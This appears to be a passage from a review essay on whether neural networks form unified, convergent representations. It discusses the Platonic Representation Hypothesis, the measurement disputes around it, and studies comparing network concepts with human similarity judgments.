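The overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number that appear in either set. A value of 0.145 means about a quarter of the units for English words are also among the units for digits. This is far from complete sharing but well above chance, since two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap did better on sums in English words, and when a model hardly used its digit units on a worded sum, it nearly always got the sum wrong. As de Varda and colleagues point out, using the same units does not prove that a model uses the same algorithm for both formats.

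Factual recall shows a similar mixture. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a route from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with its activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model had two mechanisms for the same answer. Their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

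Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* that models use very similar features for different languages and then turn them into words in language-specific ways. But Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer a question in English that requires combining several facts and fail the same question in another language. The model may lack the facts in that language, or have them but fail to retrieve them.

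There is less evidence of entanglement between broad abilities. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared the parts of five models that matter for arithmetic with those that matter for language and found them largely separate. That comparison is too coarse to detect the kind of interference seen in the apple networks, where the apple's size and the stem's shape changed together.

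Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data could explain the mixture, if common topics become unified while rare ones stay fractured. The results for arithmetic fit this, since sums in digits are presumably much more common in training data than sums in Italian words. But the rare formats are also the ones models get wrong, so these results can't show whether fracture persists once a model performs well.

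### An experiment on a large model

A better test would use only contexts in which a model already adds almost perfectly. Some should be common, such as plain sums and shopping bills, and others rare, such as sums in a little-used language or scores in an obscure board game. Researchers would find the weights that matter most for plain sums and adjust only those until the model's answers to plain sums were one too large. They would then test the model in all the other contexts without further training.

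If the model has one mechanism for addition, the other answers should also come out one too large. If addition is fractured, many of them should stay correct, especially in the rare contexts. If addition is entangled with other abilities, the model's grammar or factual recall should get worse than it does after random weight changes of the same size. The factored world hypothesis predicts little of this damage, while the fractured entangled hypothesis predicts both the damage and correct answers in some contexts.

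The researchers would have to repeat the test at several points in the network, because a change close to the output might affect only how the model writes its answers to plain sums. They should also repeat it on copies of the model saved during training. If the model began to use the common mechanism in the rare contexts as it saw more examples of them, more data would be repairing the fracture. If accuracy in those contexts rose to the same level while the change still did not affect them, the model would be like the trained skull, with correct output but a fractured internal structure.

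## Whether different networks converge on one representation

If networks with different designs and training data all arrived at the same representation, the quirks of any one network could not explain it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are starting to converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures, text or something else. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from either should develop similar representations. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar prediction, but Huh and colleagues support theirs with measurements of trained networks.

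They propose three causes:

- Many tasks: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. A network that only separates sweaters from shoes can rely on laces or on a white wall, but the wall is no help if the network also has to name materials and judge distances.
- Larger models: if there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to reach it, while small networks may each settle for a different approximation.
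- A bias to simplicity: a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

The third cause is the least certain. Gradient descent did not find the simple, symmetrical solution available to Kumar and colleagues' small skull network.

### Two measures on six items

Two networks may have different numbers of units, and nothing makes unit 7 in one correspond to unit 7 in the other. Researchers therefore show both networks the same items and compare which items each network represents as similar. Suppose that two very simple networks represent each item by a single number:

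| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 5 |
| dog | 1 | 6 |
| car | 5 | 0 |
| bus | 6 | 1 |
| apple | 10 | 10 |
| pear | 11 | 11 |

Huh and colleagues mainly used the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each item i, it takes the k nearest items in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and computes the share that appear in both:

overlap(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The score is the average over all items. In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the car's is the bus and the apple's is the pear, so with k = 1 the score is 1, the maximum. But the networks arrange the groups differently, with the vehicles in the middle in A and the animals in the middle in B.

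Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes this arrangement into account. It first subtracts each network's average, which is 5.5 in both cases, and then measures the similarity of two items by multiplying their numbers. For the cat and the dog, this gives (−5.5) × (−4.5) = 24.75 in A and (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25 in B. If K is the table of all such similarities in A and L the table for B, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

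The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Here it is only 0.26, although the networks agree completely about nearest neighbours.

Neither measure can show whether two networks separate the same factors, because rotating a representation changes neither score. A network that represents apples by size and hue would get a perfect score when compared with one that uses the 45-degree mixtures u and v.

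### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues collected 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, then measured how much each picture's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its caption. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision networks.

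The highest overlap was only 0.16, which means a picture and its caption shared about 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. By chance, they would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more of 19 benchmark tasks had more similar representations. However, 49 of the 78 had the same architecture and training method and differed mainly in their training images, so this is weaker evidence that different designs converge than a sample of 78 might seem to provide.

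Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend even among networks of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but it means the main evidence for the hypothesis depends on the choice of measure.

### Scores that rise by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

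One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. With many dimensions and few items, two unrelated representations will match to some extent by accident. The CKA that chance alone produces grows roughly in proportion to

d / n,

the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. In Gröger and colleagues' repetition of the original experiment, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in this experiment, however wide the networks are.

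The other reason is depth. The highest of many chance scores is usually well above the average one, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to choose from. If there are M pairs, the expected maximum under chance is at most

μ + C · σ · √(ln M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary and C is a constant. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which makes the second term about a quarter larger. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects add up.

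To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that a photograph of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and found the threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

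or zero if the score is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.18, so the large model's advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable language models matched those of vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other. They present this as a refinement because they found little evidence for global convergence, rather than evidence against it.

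### Structure, distance and the choice of layers

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To test global structure without relying on exact distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the six-item example, A's tree runs from cat to dog, car, bus, apple and pear, while B's runs from car to bus, cat, dog, apple and pear. The trees share three of their five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

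On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was always above chance after calibration, and it generally grew with model size. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the two networks. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores, but the growth with model size also weakened. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

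The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so networks that agree on nearest neighbours also share those links in their trees. In the six-item example, the networks share the links cat–dog, car–bus and apple–pear, but none of the links between groups. In real pairs of models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The models also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

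They also question the loss of the CKA trend. After random shuffling, the average CKA between two layers is

√(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the layers' activations vary. With 1,024 items, this is about 0.02 if both layers have 20 effective dimensions and 0.20 if both have 200. The highest chance score therefore tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers where the two networks really match. Calibrating the maximum can subtract the chance level of one pair of layers from the real score of another. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, calibration can remove a trend that exists at other layers.

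Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA over all layers, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score in the first three families but more slowly in Pythia. When Shi and colleagues instead compared only middle layers or only last layers, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

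These trends are fragile, though. Two of the families have only three sizes each. For BLOOMZ, rescaling the middle-layer activations differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. The neighbour trend therefore warrants caution too, even though it remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration.

### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which is not very local. If the collection contains only a few vehicles, a picture of a sports car will have a bus or a tractor among its neighbours because nothing closer is available. Two networks can then agree just by recognising vehicles.

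In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. In a large collection, a vision network and a language model can both choose sensible neighbours and still disagree. The vision network might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same model of car.

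When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. This suggests that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

As Shi and colleagues reply, the fall at k = 10 comes at least partly from testing the networks at a finer scale. But a single shared representation would require agreement at that scale too. Their measurements also show that the fall is not inevitable. As they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights hardly changed.

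Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so missing information could explain some of the disagreement between vision and language networks. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increase agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stops improving at 100 to 250 words and remains well below that between two vision networks. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones matched vision networks less closely than the original trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests. When they measured capability by text prediction or common sense instead, the trend partly continued.

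### An explanation from shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why networks might agree about neighbours but not distances. In their model, each thing has a few of a large number of possible attributes. A network represents the thing by adding up one direction for each of its attributes, with weights that depend on the network. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, the similarity of items 1 and 2 is roughly

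Σ m_a(1) · m_a(2), summed over every attribute a they share,

where m_a(1) is the weight of attribute a for item 1.

Suppose a cat and a dog are both furry, four-legged and kept as pets, and neither shares any attribute with a car. Any network that represents these attributes with reasonably large weights will place the cat nearer to the dog than to the car. How much nearer depends on the weights, which can vary with the training data and the task.

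Bangachev and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders often matched better across vision and language models than the original activations did, as we would expect if the networks share attributes. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models was higher for common English words than for rare ones, which fits the idea that some of the disagreement is noise from too few examples.

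If this account is right, networks share something fairly close to concepts. But the attributes don't have to be ones people know. A texture people can't see could be an attribute, just as fur could.

### Agreement with each other, with the world and with people

Convergence could mean that networks' representations match each other, the structure of the world, or people's representations. All the measurements so far compare networks only with each other.

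Huh and colleagues connect this agreement to the world with a mathematical argument. They imagine a world made of separate events and a network that learns to recognise which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the similarity it learns between observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is 3.9. Suppose also that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share either. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding descriptions, so a vision network and a language model will learn the same similarities.

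Real pictures and descriptions do not correspond one to one. Many photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that networks trained on two kinds of data may converge only to the extent that the data share information.

Even in the ideal case, the networks learn how often things occur together in their data, which may differ from how often they occur together in the world. If photographers generally preferred to photograph wolves in snow, many networks could learn the same misleading connection between the two. Landau and Keren suggest a more modest version of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever process generated their data. For most networks, that process includes people choosing what to photograph and write about. *The Representational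 Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that the representations of different networks align, but argues that this is not a good reason to infer a Platonic reality.

Networks may also agree because engineers built them in similar ways. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what a simulated environment will look like after an action. The predictors shared one design but took their input from different vision networks. Most of these vision networks were transformers, and one was a ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters. As training continued, predictors with different kinds of transformer became more similar to a reference predictor, which also used a transformer, but the predictor with the ResNet did not.

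The ResNet version was the worst at most tasks, so its representation may have differed only because it performed worse. In a maze task, however, it succeeded 76% of the time, against 72% to 74% for three of the transformer versions, and its representation was still the least similar to the reference. Those three were probably somewhat more similar because their vision networks came from the same family as the reference. Still, the result shows that networks can do a task about equally well without their representations being equally similar to the reference.

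Agreement between networks is even weaker evidence that they agree with people. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, five architectures all learned to classify photographs from changes that people could not see, so the networks shared useful features that people do not use.

Networks, data and people seem to agree about colour. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the counts to arrange the colours in space. They made similar arrangements from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All three arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The match between pictures and text is impressive, but it may partly reflect human vision, since cameras are designed to imitate human colour vision and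 the text was written by people who see colours.

### Dimensions shared by networks and brains

Brain scans allow a more direct comparison with people. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, analysed hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. They measured each dimension's universality, or how far other networks shared it, and compared the networks' representations with human brain activity recorded by functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen.

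The dimensions that the networks shared were also the ones that best matched the brain. Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. In a 2024 preprint of the study, they report that the shared dimensions include some for higher-level properties related to meaning, as well as simple visual ones.

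This is the best evidence in this area that agreement between networks has something to do with people. If the peculiarities of one architecture had produced the match with the brain, the dimensions specific to that architecture should have matched best, and they did not. The labels people gave to pictures do not easily explain the match either, since the networks had trained on different tasks. The photographs could still partly explain it, because people chose what to photograph.

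Fewer than ten dimensions may capture broad differences between images, but probably not most of the thousands of distinctions that people make between objects, which limits what the result can show about concepts. Similarity scores can also depend mostly on broad differences. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using only the three directions in which each varied most, the models' agreement was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the remaining directions. If the same is true of comparisons with the brain, a network could score well and still differ from people in its finer categories.

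What the shared dimensions represent also matters. Roth, Hebart and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, a study of 162 networks, that earlier work did not establish whether such dimensions mostly reflect categories of objects or visual properties such as edges and colours. If they mostly reflect visual properties, a network could match the brain's response to a photograph of a lemon and still group the lemon with a tennis ball rather than an orange.

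## How closely learned categories match human judgments

Researchers can test whether a network groups a lemon with an orange or with a tennis ball by presenting all three and seeing which one it treats as the odd one out. Psychologists use the same task with people. A person's choices can show that they group lemons with oranges without anyone naming the category "fruit".

Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from more than 12,000 people about which two of three objects were most alike. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, which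 has more in common with milk.

### From choices to dimensions

Researchers explain the choices by giving every object a weight on each of several hidden dimensions. Suppose there are only two, food and yellow:

| Object | Food | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 2 | 1 |
| orange | 2 | 0 |
| tennis ball | 0 | 1 |

The similarity s of two objects is the product of their weights on each dimension, added up over the dimensions. This gives 4 for the lemon and the orange, 1 for the lemon and the ball, and 0 for the orange and the ball. The probability that someone keeps objects i and j together and rejects k is

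P = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk)),

which is 94% for the lemon and the orange. For a learner with a weight of 1 wherever the table has a 2 for food, and 2 wherever it has a 1 for yellow, the lemon and the ball would stay together 94% of the time. Two learners can therefore have the same dimensions and still sort objects differently.

A program learns both the dimensions and the weights from the observed choices. It starts with random weights on, say, 150 dimensions, adjusts them until they predict the choices, and drops the dimensions on which almost all objects have weights near zero. People then name each remaining dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions inferred from human choices, including "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "red" and "long or thin".

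The choices alone can't determine these dimensions. Rotating them leaves every similarity unchanged, so mixtures of food and yellow would predict the choices equally well, just as mixtures of size and hue explained the apple pictures. To rule out most mixtures, the program allows no negative weights and favours weights of zero. "Food minus yellow", for example, would give the tennis ball a negative weight. These constraints are reasonable, since most objects have only a few notable properties, but the resulting dimensions depend on them.

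### How often people agree

People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. If 70% of them pick the tennis ball, 20% the orange and 10% the lemon, a program that always picks the ball will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no program can do better. Researchers call the average of this limit over many triplets the noise ceiling. For THINGS the ceiling is about 67%, and random guessing would score 33%, so a network that scores 60% is about four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

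How closely a model can be expected to match human judgments depends on how much people agree with each other, which varies by task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The task used only 30 items. People agreed with each other 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

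### Texture, shape and scale

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image classifiers trained on ImageNet tended to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Such a network tends to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), Sanders, Dickson and colleagues count this among the classic differences between networks and people, but cite later evidence that training with language can change this tendency.

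*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) reported that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgments, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

### A classifier as a participant

A single agreement score does not show what a network and a person have in common. To find out, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) treated an image classifier like another participant. The classifier was VGG-16, a 2014 design trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each triplet of images, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and counted the image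 outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. They collected 20 million of these choices and inferred dimensions from them by the same method as for people. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning or appearance, without knowing where it came from. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning. The network had many more dimensions that were visual, such as "green" or "stringy", or that mixed meaning and appearance. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. VGG-16 also had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-like shapes, so a network of this kind can represent shape even if it tends to classify by texture.

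Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret, and Mahner and colleagues tested in three ways whether these dimensions matched their names. They made heatmaps showing which parts of a picture raised a dimension's value, and these parts were relevant to the dimension. They used an image generator to produce pictures that maximised a dimension's value, and the pictures fitted its name. Finally, they changed the colour, shape or background of objects, and this mostly affected the dimensions they expected.

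A direct comparison with the human dimensions was less encouraging. The network's animal dimension had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh. Its string dimension included objects that were not like string, possibly because they were thin and curvy. Researchers often name a feature after the pictures that activate it most, and those pictures may all show animals even if the feature misses many other animals.

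The network and people also made many of the same choices for different reasons. For 10 million triplets, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to the choice. For people, the most important dimension was usually about meaning, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for the network. For example, a person could reject the tennis ball because it isn't food, while a network could reject it because it is fuzzy.

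The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people were judging similarity while the network was trained to separate 1,000 classes. People too might rely more on appearance if they had to name objects as fast as possible.

### Broad distinctions and category boundaries

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked whether networks match people better on some distinctions than on others. They collected a dataset called Levels, which contains judgments from 473 people on three kinds of image triplet. In the first kind, each image comes from a different category, which tests broad distinctions. In the second, all three images come from the same category. In the third, two images come from one category and the third from another, which tests category boundaries.

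The paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Two of its authors, Lampinen and Greff (2025), give an example of a broad distinction in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they focus more on features such as background colour and texture.

The table shows how often seven vision networks chose the same image as most people, before and after retraining on simulated human judgments. It also includes two versions of Google's Gemini, which takes text and images as input.

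| | Broad distinctions | Within a category | Category boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven networks, before | 35–57% | 41–63% | 70–94% |
| Seven networks, after | 66–69% | 59–63% | 93–94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 59% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person and the majority of the others | 62% | 66% | 89% |

A network can exceed the human score in the last row, because one that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%. A score above the human one means only that the network is closer to the typical answer than most individuals are.

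Before retraining, the largest ImageNet classifier, ViT-L, matched human judgments best at category boundaries (94%) and worst on broad distinctions (35%, about the same as guessing). Both results are possible because training normally penalises a classifier as much for mistaking a dog for a fish as for mistaking it for a truck. The classifier has to separate all three, but training doesn't directly push it to place dogs closer to fish than to trucks. A smaller classifier of the same type placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

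Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority on broad distinctions about as often as an individual person did, so the failure of the older classifiers doesn't fully carry over to newer systems. Gemini did score below the retrained networks, and Muttenthaler and colleagues describe it as especially weak on these distinctions.

### Retraining on simulated human judgments

THINGS has too few images to retrain a large network directly, because the network would fit those images and forget much of what it had learned before. Muttenthaler and colleagues solved this with a method they call AligNet:

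- They took SigLIP-So400m, a strong network trained on captioned pictures, and learned a linear adjustment of its representations from the human choices in THINGS. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%. This adjusted network became the teacher.
- They had the teacher pick the odd one out in 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs.
- They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments, including its uncertainty.

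For each triplet, the last step minimises

Σ p · log(p/q),

summed over the three possible pairs, where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. A second term keeps the student's weights close to their original values. The uncertainty carried over to some extent: on broad distinctions, the retrained networks were less certain about triplets on which people took longer to decide.

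Comparisons with simpler methods show where the improvement came from. The figures below are for broad distinctions in Levels.

| Network | Original | Copying the teacher without human data | Linear adjustment only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 57.8% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |

For ViT-L, about two-thirds of the gain came from copying a stronger network that had not been adjusted using human choices. For SigLIP and DINOv2, a linear adjustment alone was nearly enough, so their representations already contained most of the information needed for human-like judgments but gave it too little weight. SigLIP could have learned this information from captions. DINOv2 learned without labels or captions, so it is better evidence that broad human categories can form without them, although people still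 took and selected its training photographs.

The retrained networks also generalised better. In 32 of 40 tests, they classified new images more accurately after seeing a single example of each class. On a set of photographs that people recognise but networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are some evidence that human categories reflect useful structure in the world. But people chose the classes in these tests, and a network whose categories are closer to human ones should learn such classes more easily.

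Training on human choices reduced the mismatch, which shows that these architectures can represent broad human categories and that ordinary training often does too little to produce them. It does not show that networks would learn the same categories without being trained on those choices.

### Close fits and uneven errors in vision-language models

Some vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, match human perception closely without retraining of this kind. Sanders and colleagues had several models rate the visual similarity of pairs of rocks from a set of 360 photographs. They used the ratings to place similar rocks close together in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated this space to fit one based on human judgments. The dimensions from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, correlated with the human dimensions at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain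 size. The correlation was only 0.32 for the range from red to green, although another model, Qwen2.5-VL, reached 0.75.

Sanders and colleagues then used the spaces to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten geological categories. In their formula, two rocks at distance d have similarity

s = e^(−c·d),

where c is a constant fitted to the data, and the more similar a rock is to the known examples of a category, the more likely people are to put it there. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the space from people's own similarity ratings. One likely reason is that most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human space contained more noise. The rotation limits what the correlations show: the models' ratings contained the information in the human dimensions, but the models may not organise it along the same lines.

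*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with people on several visual tasks and found a less consistent match. In one task, each model had to name the object in a black silhouette, so texture could not help. People got 72% right on average, and 34 of the models did better.

Athreya and Malladi also measured whether the models failed on the same silhouettes as people, with the score

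κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two observers agree on a picture if both name it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a model each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 68 pictures. If they share 15 of their 20 errors, they agree on 90, and κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69.

The average κ between two people was 0.49. Only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people reached this level: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.59, with an accuracy of 78%. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate, at 83%, but its κ was only 0.32.

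The paper's title overstates this result. Across all 45 models, more accurate models tended to make slightly more human-like errors (rank correlation 0.38). The test used only 80 silhouettes, so small differences between models mean little. A model that named every silhouette correctly would have a κ of zero because it would have no errors to compare with people's, and that would be a poor reason to deny that it had human concepts.

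The results on objects from THINGS are harder to explain away. In 56% of 500 triplets, GPT-5.5, the best of the 45 models, picked the image that people most often chose as least similar. Always choosing the same position would score 39%, and people's most common choice was 86% consistent when researchers repeated the test. These figures are not comparable with the 67% ceiling, which concerns individual choices. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48%, slightly below a version of CLIP released years earlier. However, the models may have interpreted "least similar" differently from people, since the prompt did not specify whether to judge by appearance or meaning.

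### Robins, penguins and language models

Language models trained only on text show the opposite of the classifiers' visual bias. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) predicted people's choices in THINGS from the representations of Llama 3 70B. The predictions fell below the noise ceiling, and the model diverged from people on visual dimensions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words and found that the models lacked the parts of concepts that people connect with their senses and movements.

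Processing images seems to help models match human judgments. Changde Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, inferred 66 dimensions each from the odd-one-out choices of ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model that could process images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, both sets aligned strongly with the human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that models that take both images and text matched people's choices better.

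Human categories also have an internal structure. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent this structure, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They grouped the items according to how each of more than 40 models represented them. In each model's best layer, the groups' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60.

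The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", then compared the resulting order with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the newer models that generate text.

They also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. Their measure is

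L = I(X; C) + β · D,

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category, and β sets the balance. Eight words in two groups of four have an I of 1 bit. Putting each word in its own group would reduce D to zero but raise I to 3 bits. The groups formed from the models' representations had a lower L than human categories, which Shani and colleagues interpret as efficiency at the cost of nuance. But the algorithm that formed those groups works by making D small, and nobody designed human categories to do that, so a lower L is weak evidence about how models use concepts.

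The typicality result also depends on the method. For models that generate text, Shani and colleagues measured the low correlations at the input layer, before the model has processed the word. The correlations were even lower in the layers that best separated the categories. However, a model might still correctly rank birds by typicality if asked.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models 35,000 questions each about which of two things is more similar to a third. They argue that giving models the same kind of test as people is fairer because nobody has a general way to tell which part of a model holds its knowledge of meaning. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions matched people significantly better, while the number of parameters mattered little. Part of this advantage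 may come from being better at answering questions in the required form. Studdiford and colleagues did not test typicality, so their results don't show whether Shani and colleagues' result would also appear in the models' answers.

### What similarity judgments leave out

Similarity judgments can show that a network separates the things people separate, and roughly which properties it uses to do so. They are weaker evidence that it has the human concept. They don't test Freiesleben's second condition, that removing the part of the network that represents a concept should remove the concept's effect. Most of these studies also use objects one can photograph. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 words for emotions, but agreement about objects or emotions reveals little about whether a network understands promises or fairness as people do.

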